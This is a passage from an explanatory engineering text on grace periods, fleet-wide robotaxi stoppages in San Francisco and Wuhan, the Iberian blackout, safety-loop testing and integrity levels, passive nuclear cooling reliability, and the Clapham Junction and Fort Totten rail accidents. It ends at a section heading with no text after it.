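For a cold store, the grace period is the time that the contents take to warm from their storage temperature to the highest safe one. If the heat leaking in is proportional to the temperature difference, that time is

t = (m × c / U) × ln[(A − S) / (A − L)]

where m is the mass of the contents, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, U is the heat that leaks in per second for each degree of difference, A is the outside temperature, S is the starting temperature and L is the limit.

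A hypothetical trailer holds 15,000 kg of chemical, for which c is 2,000 joules per kilogram per degree. The trailer lets in 60 watts per degree of difference between the outside air and the contents. The air is at 30°C, and the contents start at −20°C and must not rise above 0°C. Then m × c / U is 500,000 seconds, or 139 hours. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 50/30, which is 0.51, gives a grace period of about 71 hours.

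The formula also shows what would lengthen it:

| Change | Grace period |
|---|---|
| None | 71 hours |
| Chill the contents to −30°C beforehand | 96 hours |
| Halve the heat leaking in | 142 hours |
| Store half as much in the same trailer | 35 hours |

In the last row, half the chemical makes a smaller fire but warms up twice as fast, so reducing a hazard can shorten the time available to deal with it. The reduction is still worth making if the smaller fire would hurt nobody. If the same people would be hurt either way, the designer would do better to improve the insulation.

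The calculation leaves out the heat that the peroxide itself produces, so the real grace period is somewhat shorter than the calculated one. Above a certain temperature, which depends on the chemical and the packaging, the peroxide produces heat faster than it can lose it, and the decomposition speeds up. The temperature limit in the formula has to be well below that point.

### Three ways to keep a system safe

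Whether waiting helps depends on how the hazard changes over time. Decay heat falls, so each extra tonne of water lasts longer than the one before, and a reactor that has been kept cool through the first few weeks is much easier to keep safe afterwards. The pull of a slope stays constant, so no finite supply of air for the brakes can hold a vehicle there indefinitely. Warm peroxides become more dangerous the longer they are left.

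The most thorough solution is to reduce the stored hazard. A railway can park oil trains on level track, and a chemical plant can make its unstable products in smaller batches and ship them before a hurricane. Reactor designers cannot remove decay heat, but they can spread it out, as the HTR-PM does. These measures don't depend on anyone turning up, but they usually reduce output, raise costs or cause inconvenience every day, including the many days when nothing fails.

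A designer who cannot reduce the hazard enough can **lengthen the grace period** with a bigger tank, thicker insulation or a colder store. A full reservoir does the same for a town whose water pumps have stopped. The extra time helps only if it outlasts the event that caused the stop. At Crosby, the evacuation lasted until 4 September, six days after the refrigeration failed, so staying cold for three days would not have prevented the fire, though ten days might have.

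When the hazard will outlast any practical grace period, the designer has to specify who must intervene and with what equipment. For the AP1000, the plant's own operators must do so by the end of the third day, using diesel generators, a pump and a tank of water already on the site. A plan that says only that emergency services will attend is not specific enough. At Lac-Mégantic, they attended and switched off the locomotive's engine because nobody had told them it was keeping the train's air brakes on.

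The plan should also specify how these people will reach the site if the roads are flooded, what they need to know, and how they can tell whether the system is still safe when its instruments have no power. The designer should then check the plan against the events most likely to cause the stop. If the same flood or earthquake could keep the people away, the design needs a longer grace period or a last-resort way to end the hazard deliberately. The authorities at Crosby had to improvise a last resort on 3 September, when they set fire to the remaining trailers while the neighbourhood was still empty.

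## Checking what happens when many units stop at once

At Crosby, the backup power and the refrigerated trailers failed together because they stood on the same flooded ground. A fleet of machines can fail together in a similar way, even if each machine has a sound safe state. Traffic can usually get around one driverless taxi stopped in the street, but a hundred stopping within a few minutes can close roads, delay ambulances and overwhelm the people responsible for clearing the taxis.

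### Why a fleet differs from one machine

Machines of the same kind often depend on the same software, data link, power supply or control room, so one fault can stop them all. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars running day and night, and each breaks down once in 1,000 hours, at random and independently of the others, and stands for half an hour. Each car is out of action 0.05% of the time, so an average of 0.5 cars are stopped at any moment, and a hundred breakdowns at once will practically never happen.

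Now suppose all the cars also rely on one data link, which fails for half an hour once a year. Each car's time out of action rises only from 0.05% to about 0.056%, but all 1,000 cars stop together when the link fails. A safety record that counts stops per car would barely show the difference.

The cars also share the road, so two that stop side by side can close a street that either one alone would have left half open. They share a rescue crew too, usually one sized for an ordinary day, when an average of half a car is stopped. Hu Minghe, writing for the business news site Bamboo Works, compares one failed robotaxi to a product problem and a hundred in traffic to an infrastructure problem.

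### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice but does not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

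Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable difficulty with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

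Stopped cars remained in the streets after the service was suspended. The city's reports of trouble with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency counted 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

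Waymo cars obstructed the fire department in three incidents. One was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation, another blocked a crew on its way to a different fire, and a third delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. Most of that time was spent on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The calls occupied dispatchers on an evening when the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

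The agency admits that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's own figures are also ambiguous. Its fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, some of which were ordinary traffic delays. But more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which suggests that very few of the cars were broken. At least some were standing in the road because nobody had answered them.

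### How a help desk can stop a fleet

A simple calculation shows why the backlog could grow so suddenly. Suppose a fleet has N cars and c remote assistants, each request takes an assistant s minutes, and each car drives for D minutes between requests. When the assistants are fully occupied, they answer c/s requests per minute, so they get round the whole fleet once every N × s/c minutes. A car drives for D of those minutes and stands still for the rest:

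W = N × s/c − D

where W is the time that a car waits for each answer, including the minute or so that the assistant spends on it.

A hypothetical fleet of 800 cars has 20 assistants, who each take one minute per request. On a normal day each car needs help once every two hours, so the assistants get fewer than seven requests a minute and could handle 20. In a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants need 40 minutes to help every car once, so each car drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 30. At any moment about 600 cars are stationary.

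| Change | Wait per request | Cars stationary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Double the assistants to 40 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Halve the time per request | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Halve how often each car asks | 20 minutes | 400 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stuck. Eliminating the queue would take about 73 assistants, nearly four times as many as the company employs, and they would have almost nothing to do on other days, so it is more practical to have the cars send fewer requests for help.

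Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting. Smith also suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which would lengthen the delays.

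Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The company has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there account for the outage and send fewer requests. This is the right kind of change, because it reduces the number of requests instead of relying on faster answers. But the cars presumably receive this information over a data link, which a larger disaster could also take down. Smith notes that if wireless communications had failed completely, the cars could not have received any help.

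At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company and the city agreed that they relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars. The city's head of emergency management said that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). San Francisco has asked the state regulator to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with requirements that grow with fleet size. Waymo told the regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that its new rules needed to address.

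That is hard to accept, because the company had fixed the problem of dark traffic lights, but an earthquake or a flood would raise many different questions. During an unrelated emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan, apparently at almost the same time. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers could not easily walk away, and a few people were stuck for up to two hours.

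FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car showed a message saying that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent blamed a network fault and said the passenger could leave, and the door opened normally. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes other passengers who got no useful help from the button or the phone in the car and had to wait for traffic police. It also reports several collisions in which drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. The police said that nobody was hurt.

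Nobody has publicly established the cause. The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. The most specific explanation, from 凤凰网, is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a stop in place. That fits what the agent told the passenger, but the article gives no source for it.

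Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's. Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. In mid-April, three ministries told local governments to check their road tests and strengthen their oversight, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. An industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August, people could order an Apollo Go car in a few outlying districts of Wuhan, but not in the busy centre.

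China also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars in July 2026, to take effect a year later. 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), an official announcement in a legal newspaper, says the standard specifies when a car must begin a stop of this kind and how it must carry it out. Work on the standard had started in 2025, so it was not simply a response to the Wuhan incident. 凤凰网 reports that the draft completed in June required a car to control itself sensibly with its own equipment if communications became unstable or remote assistance failed. If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their connection to the cloud, that rule addresses the cause.

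### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot finish its trip, the stopped state it reaches is called a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system brings the vehicle to "in order to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss". The engineering society SAE also uses the term in J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. An older SAE definition, cited in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), did not say that the vehicle had to be stopped.

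The definition of a "minimal risk condition" requires only that the stop be meant to reduce risk, although the name suggests that the risk will be as low as possible. A car parked in a side street meets the definition. A car stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road at night arguably does too, if driving on would have been more dangerous.

Smith has argued for years that the definition needs to include a minimum level of safety that a stop must reach to count. The definition affects how regulators and customers classify a car. A level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. If a Waymo car merely pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car still depends on a person, although that person is in a distant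 office.

Smith's argument is persuasive. Without a floor, a company can say that its cars always reach a minimal risk condition while revealing very little about where they will end up. However, a badly damaged car may be unable to meet a fixed floor. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different kinds of damage. A car might aim for a parking space, then for the side of the road, and stop in its lane only if it could not steer. The designer could then set the floor according to which of the car's systems still work.

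The floor and the hierarchy each apply to one vehicle at a time, so neither accounts for many vehicles stopping at once. If a hundred cars each pull onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, every car meets a reasonable floor, but together they block the lane that ambulances use.

### The case for stopping anyway

There is a good argument that the cars were right to stop. A car that isn't sure it can safely cross an intersection may hit someone if it goes, but mostly causes delay if it waits. Waymo told the regulator that its cars wait for this reason. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the Wuhan stop was probably a deliberate safety measure. Neither event is known to have killed anyone.

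Moving off can also be worse than staying put. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath. A rule that cars must always clear the lane would have required the manoeuvre that injured her further.

Stopping at once is usually correct for a single car that cannot detect what is around it. But the cars in San Francisco could still detect their surroundings, steer and brake, and if the unofficial explanation is right, so could those in Wuhan. They had lost advice or a data link. A car in that position can often creep across the junction when it is clear, or turn into a side street and park, so stopping dead was rarely the only alternative to driving on blindly.

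The argument also gets weaker as more cars stop. Each car avoids about the same risk by stopping, but later cars do more harm by blocking the road because they may fill the last gaps that traffic could use to get past. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that analysts suspect Baidu's safe-stop mechanism had not adequately allowed for this.

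### The Iberian blackout

On an electricity grid, one unit's protective stop can directly cause another. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power shortly after 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. In its final report, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including grid oscillations, weak voltage control and a rapid series of generator disconnections.

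Power plants have protective equipment that disconnects them when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can damage them. For the plant, this is a sensible stop. For the grid, it made the problem worse, in the following way:

1. The voltage on parts of the Spanish grid rose, and some plants disconnected.
2. Many of those plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of it pushes the voltage up. Once the plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing it.
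3. The lines also carried less power than before, and a long, lightly loaded line produces reactive power of its own.
4. The voltage therefore rose further, and more plants disconnected.

The first large loss was about 355 MW near Granada. About 20 seconds later, some 730 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and roughly another 930 MW in several provinces followed within about a second. The failure then spread across the peninsula. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers to balance the lost supply, but they could not prevent the collapse. These defences were built for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The blackout came about half a minute after the Granada loss.

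The disconnection at Granada was unnecessary, because the voltage on the main grid was still within its permitted range when protection on the plants' side disconnected them. But even if every plant had disconnected at exactly its specified limit, plants with similar limits would still have tended to disconnect together.

The obvious remedy is for plants to stay connected through a brief disturbance and help control the voltage. Many of Spain's solar and wind plants could not help control it because the rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Equipment that stays connected must either tolerate higher voltages or run some risk of damage. Plant owners naturally want a cautious limit for disconnecting, so somebody responsible for the whole grid has to set it.

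Recovery was also slow, taking more than 15 hours after a collapse that lasted half a minute. Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so the operators had to rebuild the network piece by piece, beginning with the few plants that don't and with supplies from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission grid was working again soon after midnight, and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

### Perrow's argument

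The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island. He classified systems by two properties. In a **tightly coupled** system, events follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with **complex interactions**, the parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time.

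Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Better management can't fully solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, and it is hard for one organisation to provide both.

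The Iberian blackout fits this account well. Nobody could have intervened usefully in the last half-minute, several separate weaknesses combined, and the devices that protected individual plants helped bring down the grid. But the accident may not have been inevitable. Engineers already understood that disconnecting plants which absorb reactive power raises the voltage, and different rules for voltage control might well have stopped the cascade.

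Perrow's theory fits the San Francisco case poorly, and using it would excuse Waymo too easily. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that PG&E, the electricity company, recorded the start of the outage at 1:09 p.m. The backlog of requests did not build up until about 5 p.m., so Waymo had nearly four hours in which it could have taken cars off the road. The interaction was not obscure either. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, called the failure entirely foreseeable, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time.

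If a lost cloud connection caused the Wuhan incident, the system was tightly coupled but not very complex. One fault would have reached the whole group of cars by one path, and an engineer could have found it by asking what the cars would do if the connection failed.

Perrow's argument about coupling is more useful to a designer than his claim that accidents are inevitable. That claim is hard to test, because a long run without an accident can always mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. Coupling can be measured and often reduced. A car that can cross a junction without waiting for a reply is less tightly coupled to the rest of its fleet than one that has to wait. Similarly, a power plant that can ride out a few seconds of high voltage is less tightly coupled to the grid than one that can't.

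### What to check

**How many units can stop together?** The designer should list everything the units share, including networks, servers, software versions, maps, security certificates, protection settings and the weather, and count how many units a problem with each one would stop. The design has to cope with the largest count. If that is too high, the designer can divide the fleet between two networks, or send new software to 5% of the cars first.

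A useful check is to map where all the units are at the busiest hour and mark each one as stopped. Bridges, tunnels, fire stations, hospital entrances and single-lane streets need particular attention, as do the fleet's own depots, where many units gather. If the result is unacceptable, the units need no-stopping areas and enough independent control to leave them. Limiting how many units may enter an area is cruder, but it does not depend on anything working during the emergency.

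New rules in Shanghai require the operator of a test or demonstration car that gets stuck with nobody on board to send staff within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models. This is a good rule for one car, but if 100 stop together and each takes a crew half an hour to reach and move, ten crews will need five hours. The operator should not count on police and firefighters to help, because whatever stopped the fleet may be keeping them busy. San Francisco's fire department had 58% more calls than usual on the day of the power cut.

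**Does the stop itself need remote staff?** A car that waits in a traffic lane for a remote assistant to reply is not yet in a safe state. It still depends on a working link, a free assistant and that assistant's judgement, and a large emergency tends to take away all three at once. The designer should therefore assume that no reply will come and work out where each unit ends up. Shanghai's rules require one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one for every three cars with approval. Even at the lower ratio, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have needed at least 277 officers, although Waymo's assistants have a more limited job. A cheaper solution is a time limit, after which the car uses its own sensors to get out of the traffic and park.

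## Testing the stop and keeping it working

A fleet operator soon notices if its cars stop too readily, but a stop that no longer works can stay hidden for years because most protective equipment is idle until an emergency. Staff have to find such faults by testing, and how often and how well they test can matter as much as the equipment itself.

### How often a shutdown loop fails when needed

A shutdown loop in a process plant typically has a sensor, a controller that compares the sensor's reading with a limit, and a valve that closes when the reading passes the limit. Some faults close the valve and stop the plant, so staff notice them at once. Others leave the valve unable to close, and these dangerous faults may go unnoticed until someone tests the loop or an emergency occurs.

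Suppose a loop has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours on average, or about one in 114 years. Staff test it every year and repair any fault they find. The failure is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The average chance of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the loop doesn't work when the plant needs it, is therefore

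PFD = λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A year has 8,760 hours, so the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. With a test every five years it is about 0.022.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret this figure as the share of time the protection is out of action. With the yearly test, that averages 38 hours a year, but most loops of this kind will work all year and a few will be out of action for months.

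The international standard IEC 61508 groups protective functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these bands for protection that acts only occasionally:

| Level | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The same loop falls in the SIL 2 band when tested yearly and in the SIL 1 band when tested every five years. A manufacturer's SIL certificate for a valve is therefore a poor guide to a plant's protection unless the owner also keeps to the test schedule. This calculation leaves out the standard's further requirements for design and software.

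### Why a second channel helps less than expected

The designer could add a second, identical loop, so that either one can stop the plant. If the two failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t after a test would be about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. For yearly tests this average is 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for a single loop.

Identical loops don't fail independently, however. The same dirt can block both valves, and the same technician can set both sensors wrongly. Engineers allow for this by assuming that a share of failures, called β, disables both loops at once. Leaving out repair times and any faults that the equipment detects itself, the standard's formula becomes

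PFD = [(1 − β) × λ × T]² / 3 + β × λ × T / 2

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00044.

| Arrangement | Test every year | Test every five years |
|---|---|---|
| One loop | 0.0044 (SIL 2) | 0.022 (SIL 1) |
| Two loops, fully independent | 0.000026 (SIL 4) | 0.00064 (SIL 3) |
| Two loops, 10% common-cause share | 0.00046 (SIL 3) | 0.0027 (SIL 2) |

The second loop makes the protection about 10 times better instead of 170. Shared causes now account for 95% of the remaining risk, so a third identical loop would add very little in this simple model. Cutting the shared causes to 5% would nearly halve the risk. The designer can do this by using a different type of valve or sensor in the second loop, and by having different people test the two loops on different days.

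The 10% figure is more a convention than a measurement. Ding and colleagues call it conservative for the emergency-stop circuit they cite, and the 61508 Association finds that people typically use the most cautious values without a proper evaluation.

Maintenance can be the shared cause. At Three Mile Island, the backup feedwater pumps started on time, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves on both lines were shut. Staff had probably left them shut after a routine test of the backup system two days earlier. An operator noticed after eight minutes, and the delay probably made little difference to the outcome.

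### What a test can miss

The calculation so far assumes that a test finds every dangerous fault. The 61508 Association checks this assumption for a shutdown valve by comparing the test procedure with a list of the ways such valves fail. Closing the valve and timing it reveals whether it is stuck or slow. But the procedure in the Association's example has no leak test, and internal leakage makes up 15% of the failures, so the test covers only 85% of them.

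In the one-loop example, suppose the yearly test misses 15% of dangerous faults, which remain until the owner replaces the equipment at ten years. The faults the test can find contribute 0.85 × 0.0044, or 0.0037. The others contribute 0.15 × 0.044, or 0.0066. The total is just over 0.01, so the loop drops to SIL 1 even though staff have done every test on time.

The Association's example is a pressure-protection system with three sensors, two of which must agree, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. It would fail about once in 717 demands with perfect yearly tests and once in 295 with realistic ones. In both cases, the valves cause roughly three-quarters or more of the failures, and the electronics that process the sensor signals cause less than 0.2%. An owner with limited money should therefore spend it on testing the valves.

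Testing more often can leave a plant less protected, because the protection may be off during the test. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a Norwegian method that counts this downtime separately. If each test of the single loop takes eight hours with the plant running and the loop switched off, monthly tests leave the plant unprotected about 1.1% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for yearly tests. The best interval for this loop is around five and a half months. Staff can avoid the problem by testing when the plant is already shut down for another reason.

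### How spurious trips lead to bypasses

A second valve improves safety, but it can also close when it shouldn't. In the 61508 Association's data, each valve assembly has 3.9 safe failures per million hours and 2.1 undetected dangerous ones. If every safe failure closed the valve, a pair would stop the plant about once in 15 years. A large site with a hundred such pairs would have about seven spurious trips a year.

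Each trip can lose the plant a day's production or more, and restarting has its own dangers. Designers try to limit spurious trips through sensor voting, as with the three sensors above, so that one false reading can't stop the plant. The Norwegian method calculates lost production alongside safety for the same reason (Lundteigen, 2007).

When trips keep happening, staff are tempted to bypass the protection with a switch or a piece of wire that makes the controller ignore a sensor. The first bypass is often reasonable, for example when a sensor has given three false alarms, everyone agrees it is faulty, and a replacement is due within days. But if the part arrives late, the shift changes, and the plant runs well without the sensor, the people on duty a few weeks later may not know the bypass exists.

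A single loop bypassed for two weeks a year is out of action 3.8% of the time, nearly nine times the 0.44% caused by all its hidden faults, but the calculation on file will still show SIL 2.

Staff also disable alarms they no longer trust. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night.

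Rules against bypassing are necessary, but they work poorly if the false trips continue. Fixing the cause of the trips is a better remedy, as is fitting a spare sensor so that staff can take one out of service safely. Any remaining bypass should have an expiry time, appear on the operators' screen and need approval from a second person, who should ask what will protect the plant while the bypass is in place.

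### Putting a number on a passive system

Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate by counting failures among many similar valves. They have no such record for natural circulation, in which water flows because hot water rises. The water can flow too slowly to remove the heat even when every pipe and valve is working.

The pressure that drives natural circulation is small. If the cool water in a loop is 50 kg per cubic metre denser than the hot water, and the loop is 10 m high, the driving pressure is 50 × 9.8 × 10, or about 4,900 pascals, roughly a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. A reactor's main pumps supply more than a hundred times as much. An obstruction that reduces the pressure by 1,000 pascals would hardly affect the pumped flow, but it would use up a fifth of the pressure driving natural circulation.

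WENRA, the European regulators' association, warned in its 2018 report that passive cooling may work only within a narrow range of conditions. Hot weather can weaken a system that releases heat into the air, a fire can upset the temperature differences that drive the flow, and an earthquake can bend a pipe. A design may also have a "cliff edge", where a slight further change makes it stop working altogether.

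Testing could settle many of these doubts, but full-scale tests are rare. Engineers often use smaller models instead, and WENRA notes that it is hard to know how the results change with size. Some parts, such as valves opened by an explosive charge, are awkward to test because the test can destroy them. Working plants also provide little evidence, since their ordinary pumps usually deal with a problem before the passive system has to act. About 150 specialists at a 2026 Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) workshop reported that the cost of large experiments still limits the data, especially for new designs and for systems that must run for a long time.

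Galushin, Trundle and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Assessment of Reliability of Passive Safety Systems*, attempted the calculation for the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor. It has isolation condensers like those at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, arranged in three loops, any one of which can remove the decay heat. The team simulated a reactor shutdown 93 times, varying the uncertain inputs each time. The hottest fuel cladding averaged about 296°C, with little variation between runs, and the limit is 1,204°C. Every statistical method the team tried gave a failure probability of zero.

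The team didn't accept a figure of zero, because the model left out some of the physics, including gas that won't condense. They chose one in ten million instead, partly because the least likely event elsewhere in the analysis had about that probability. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the figure a judgement rather than a result of the model.

With that figure included, the whole system would fail about once in four million demands. False signals that close the isolation valves caused more than 80% of the failures, mostly while one loop was out of service for maintenance. A false signal also closed the valves at Fukushima. Natural circulation seemed to matter very little, because making it a hundred times less reliable raised the estimated frequency of core damage by only 0.6%.

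That last result is less reassuring because Galushin and colleagues assumed that circulation fails independently in each loop and, as they acknowledge, did not consider a common cause. Suppose circulation in a loop fails once in 100,000 demands, as in their pessimistic case, and 10% of these failures affect all three loops. The shared failures alone would then be about four times as likely as all the failures in the original estimate.

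In *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis*, written for the American electricity industry's research institute, Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main methods for estimating the reliability of passive systems. Estimates sometimes changed by orders of magnitude depending on which uncertainties the analysts included. Regulators have therefore tended to look at safety margins rather than the exact probability of failure. For the BWRX-300, the margin of about 900 degrees is more informative than the failure probability of one in ten million, though the margin applies only to the shutdown that the team simulated.

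A passive system also depends on the people who build and maintain it. WENRA's examples include tools and other foreign objects left behind during construction. Builders and maintenance workers have much more time than an operator in an emergency, but two railway accidents show that they can defeat a fail-safe design.

### The loose wire at Clapham Junction

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train near Clapham Junction in London passed a signal that should have been red, ran into the back of a stationary train, and then struck a third train coming the other way. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the signal failure to a single wire.

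The new signal had a closed track circuit, in which a train cuts off the current to a relay and the signal turns red. Two weeks earlier, on Sunday 27 November, a senior technician had connected the signal in a relay room about a mile away. The new wiring took the signal's current through an additional relay, which would cut that current when a train entered the first stretch of track beyond the signal. The old wire bypassed that relay, so the technician had to disconnect the wire at both ends.

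He disconnected one end of the wire and pushed it aside, without cutting it back or tying it out of the way. The other end stayed connected to a fuse. On 11 December he returned to the room to replace an adjacent relay and disturbed the wire while doing so. Its bare end touched its old terminal, and current could then reach the signal without passing through the new relay. The next morning, a train could stand just beyond the signal without turning it red.

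Twenty-eight drivers passed the signal safely that morning because their trains were far enough apart. Several noticed a signal changing unexpectedly and reasonably assumed that the signalman had changed it. The next driver saw the faulty signal turn red in front of him and stopped at the following one to telephone the signalman. He trusted the signal behind him to protect his train, but the train from Poole ran into it.

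The relay design was almost as old as the century, but the relays were very reliable and had nothing to do with the accident. A functional test on 27 November might well have passed, since the extra wire was probably not touching anything then. Comparing the number of wires on each terminal with the diagram would have revealed it, but neither the technician, his supervisor nor the testing engineer made that check.

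The inquiry led to much stricter rules for designing, installing and testing signals. They are still in force, yet *Summary of learning* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes six later incidents in which people did not apply such rules properly. At London Waterloo in 2017, staff added temporary wiring to get round a problem during testing and left it in place when the line reopened. The wiring defeated the protection on a set of points, and the points sent a passenger train into a stationary engineering train at low speed. RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018) expresses concern that the railway was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

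### The undetected train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the automatic control system treated the track as empty.

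This circuit used an audio-frequency signal instead of a battery's steady current. A transmitter sent the signal through the rails to a receiver, and a train's axles were supposed to block it. But the transmitter had developed an unwanted oscillation. METRO Magazine's *NTSB* (2009) explains that this produced a false signal that resembled the real one and bypassed the rails to reach the receiver. The train therefore could not block it. As at Clapham, current from the wrong source kept a de-energise-to-trip circuit in its "clear" state.

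Five days before the accident, workers replaced the part that connects the circuit to the rails, which required a change in the transmitter's power. That change was within the equipment's limits and would have been harmless without the oscillation. According to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, correct tests after the work would have exposed the fault. In such a test, staff lay a metal connection across the rails to imitate a train, and its position matters.

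The metro had also had a warning in 2005, when the same kind of failure nearly caused trains to collide near Rosslyn station. Engineers had written a better test that would have found the failure, but the metro never made it routine across the network, and none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it. IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC metro crash was failure* reports that staff had also come to see track-circuit alarms as minor and needing no action.

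Faulty circuits more often show a train where there is none than miss a real one, which causes delays but no collision. When an alarm system reports both kinds of fault, staff can get used to the harmless ones and start ignoring the dangerous ones. A better system would give a separate, urgent alarm when a train disappears from one circuit without appearing on the next.

### Deliberate interference

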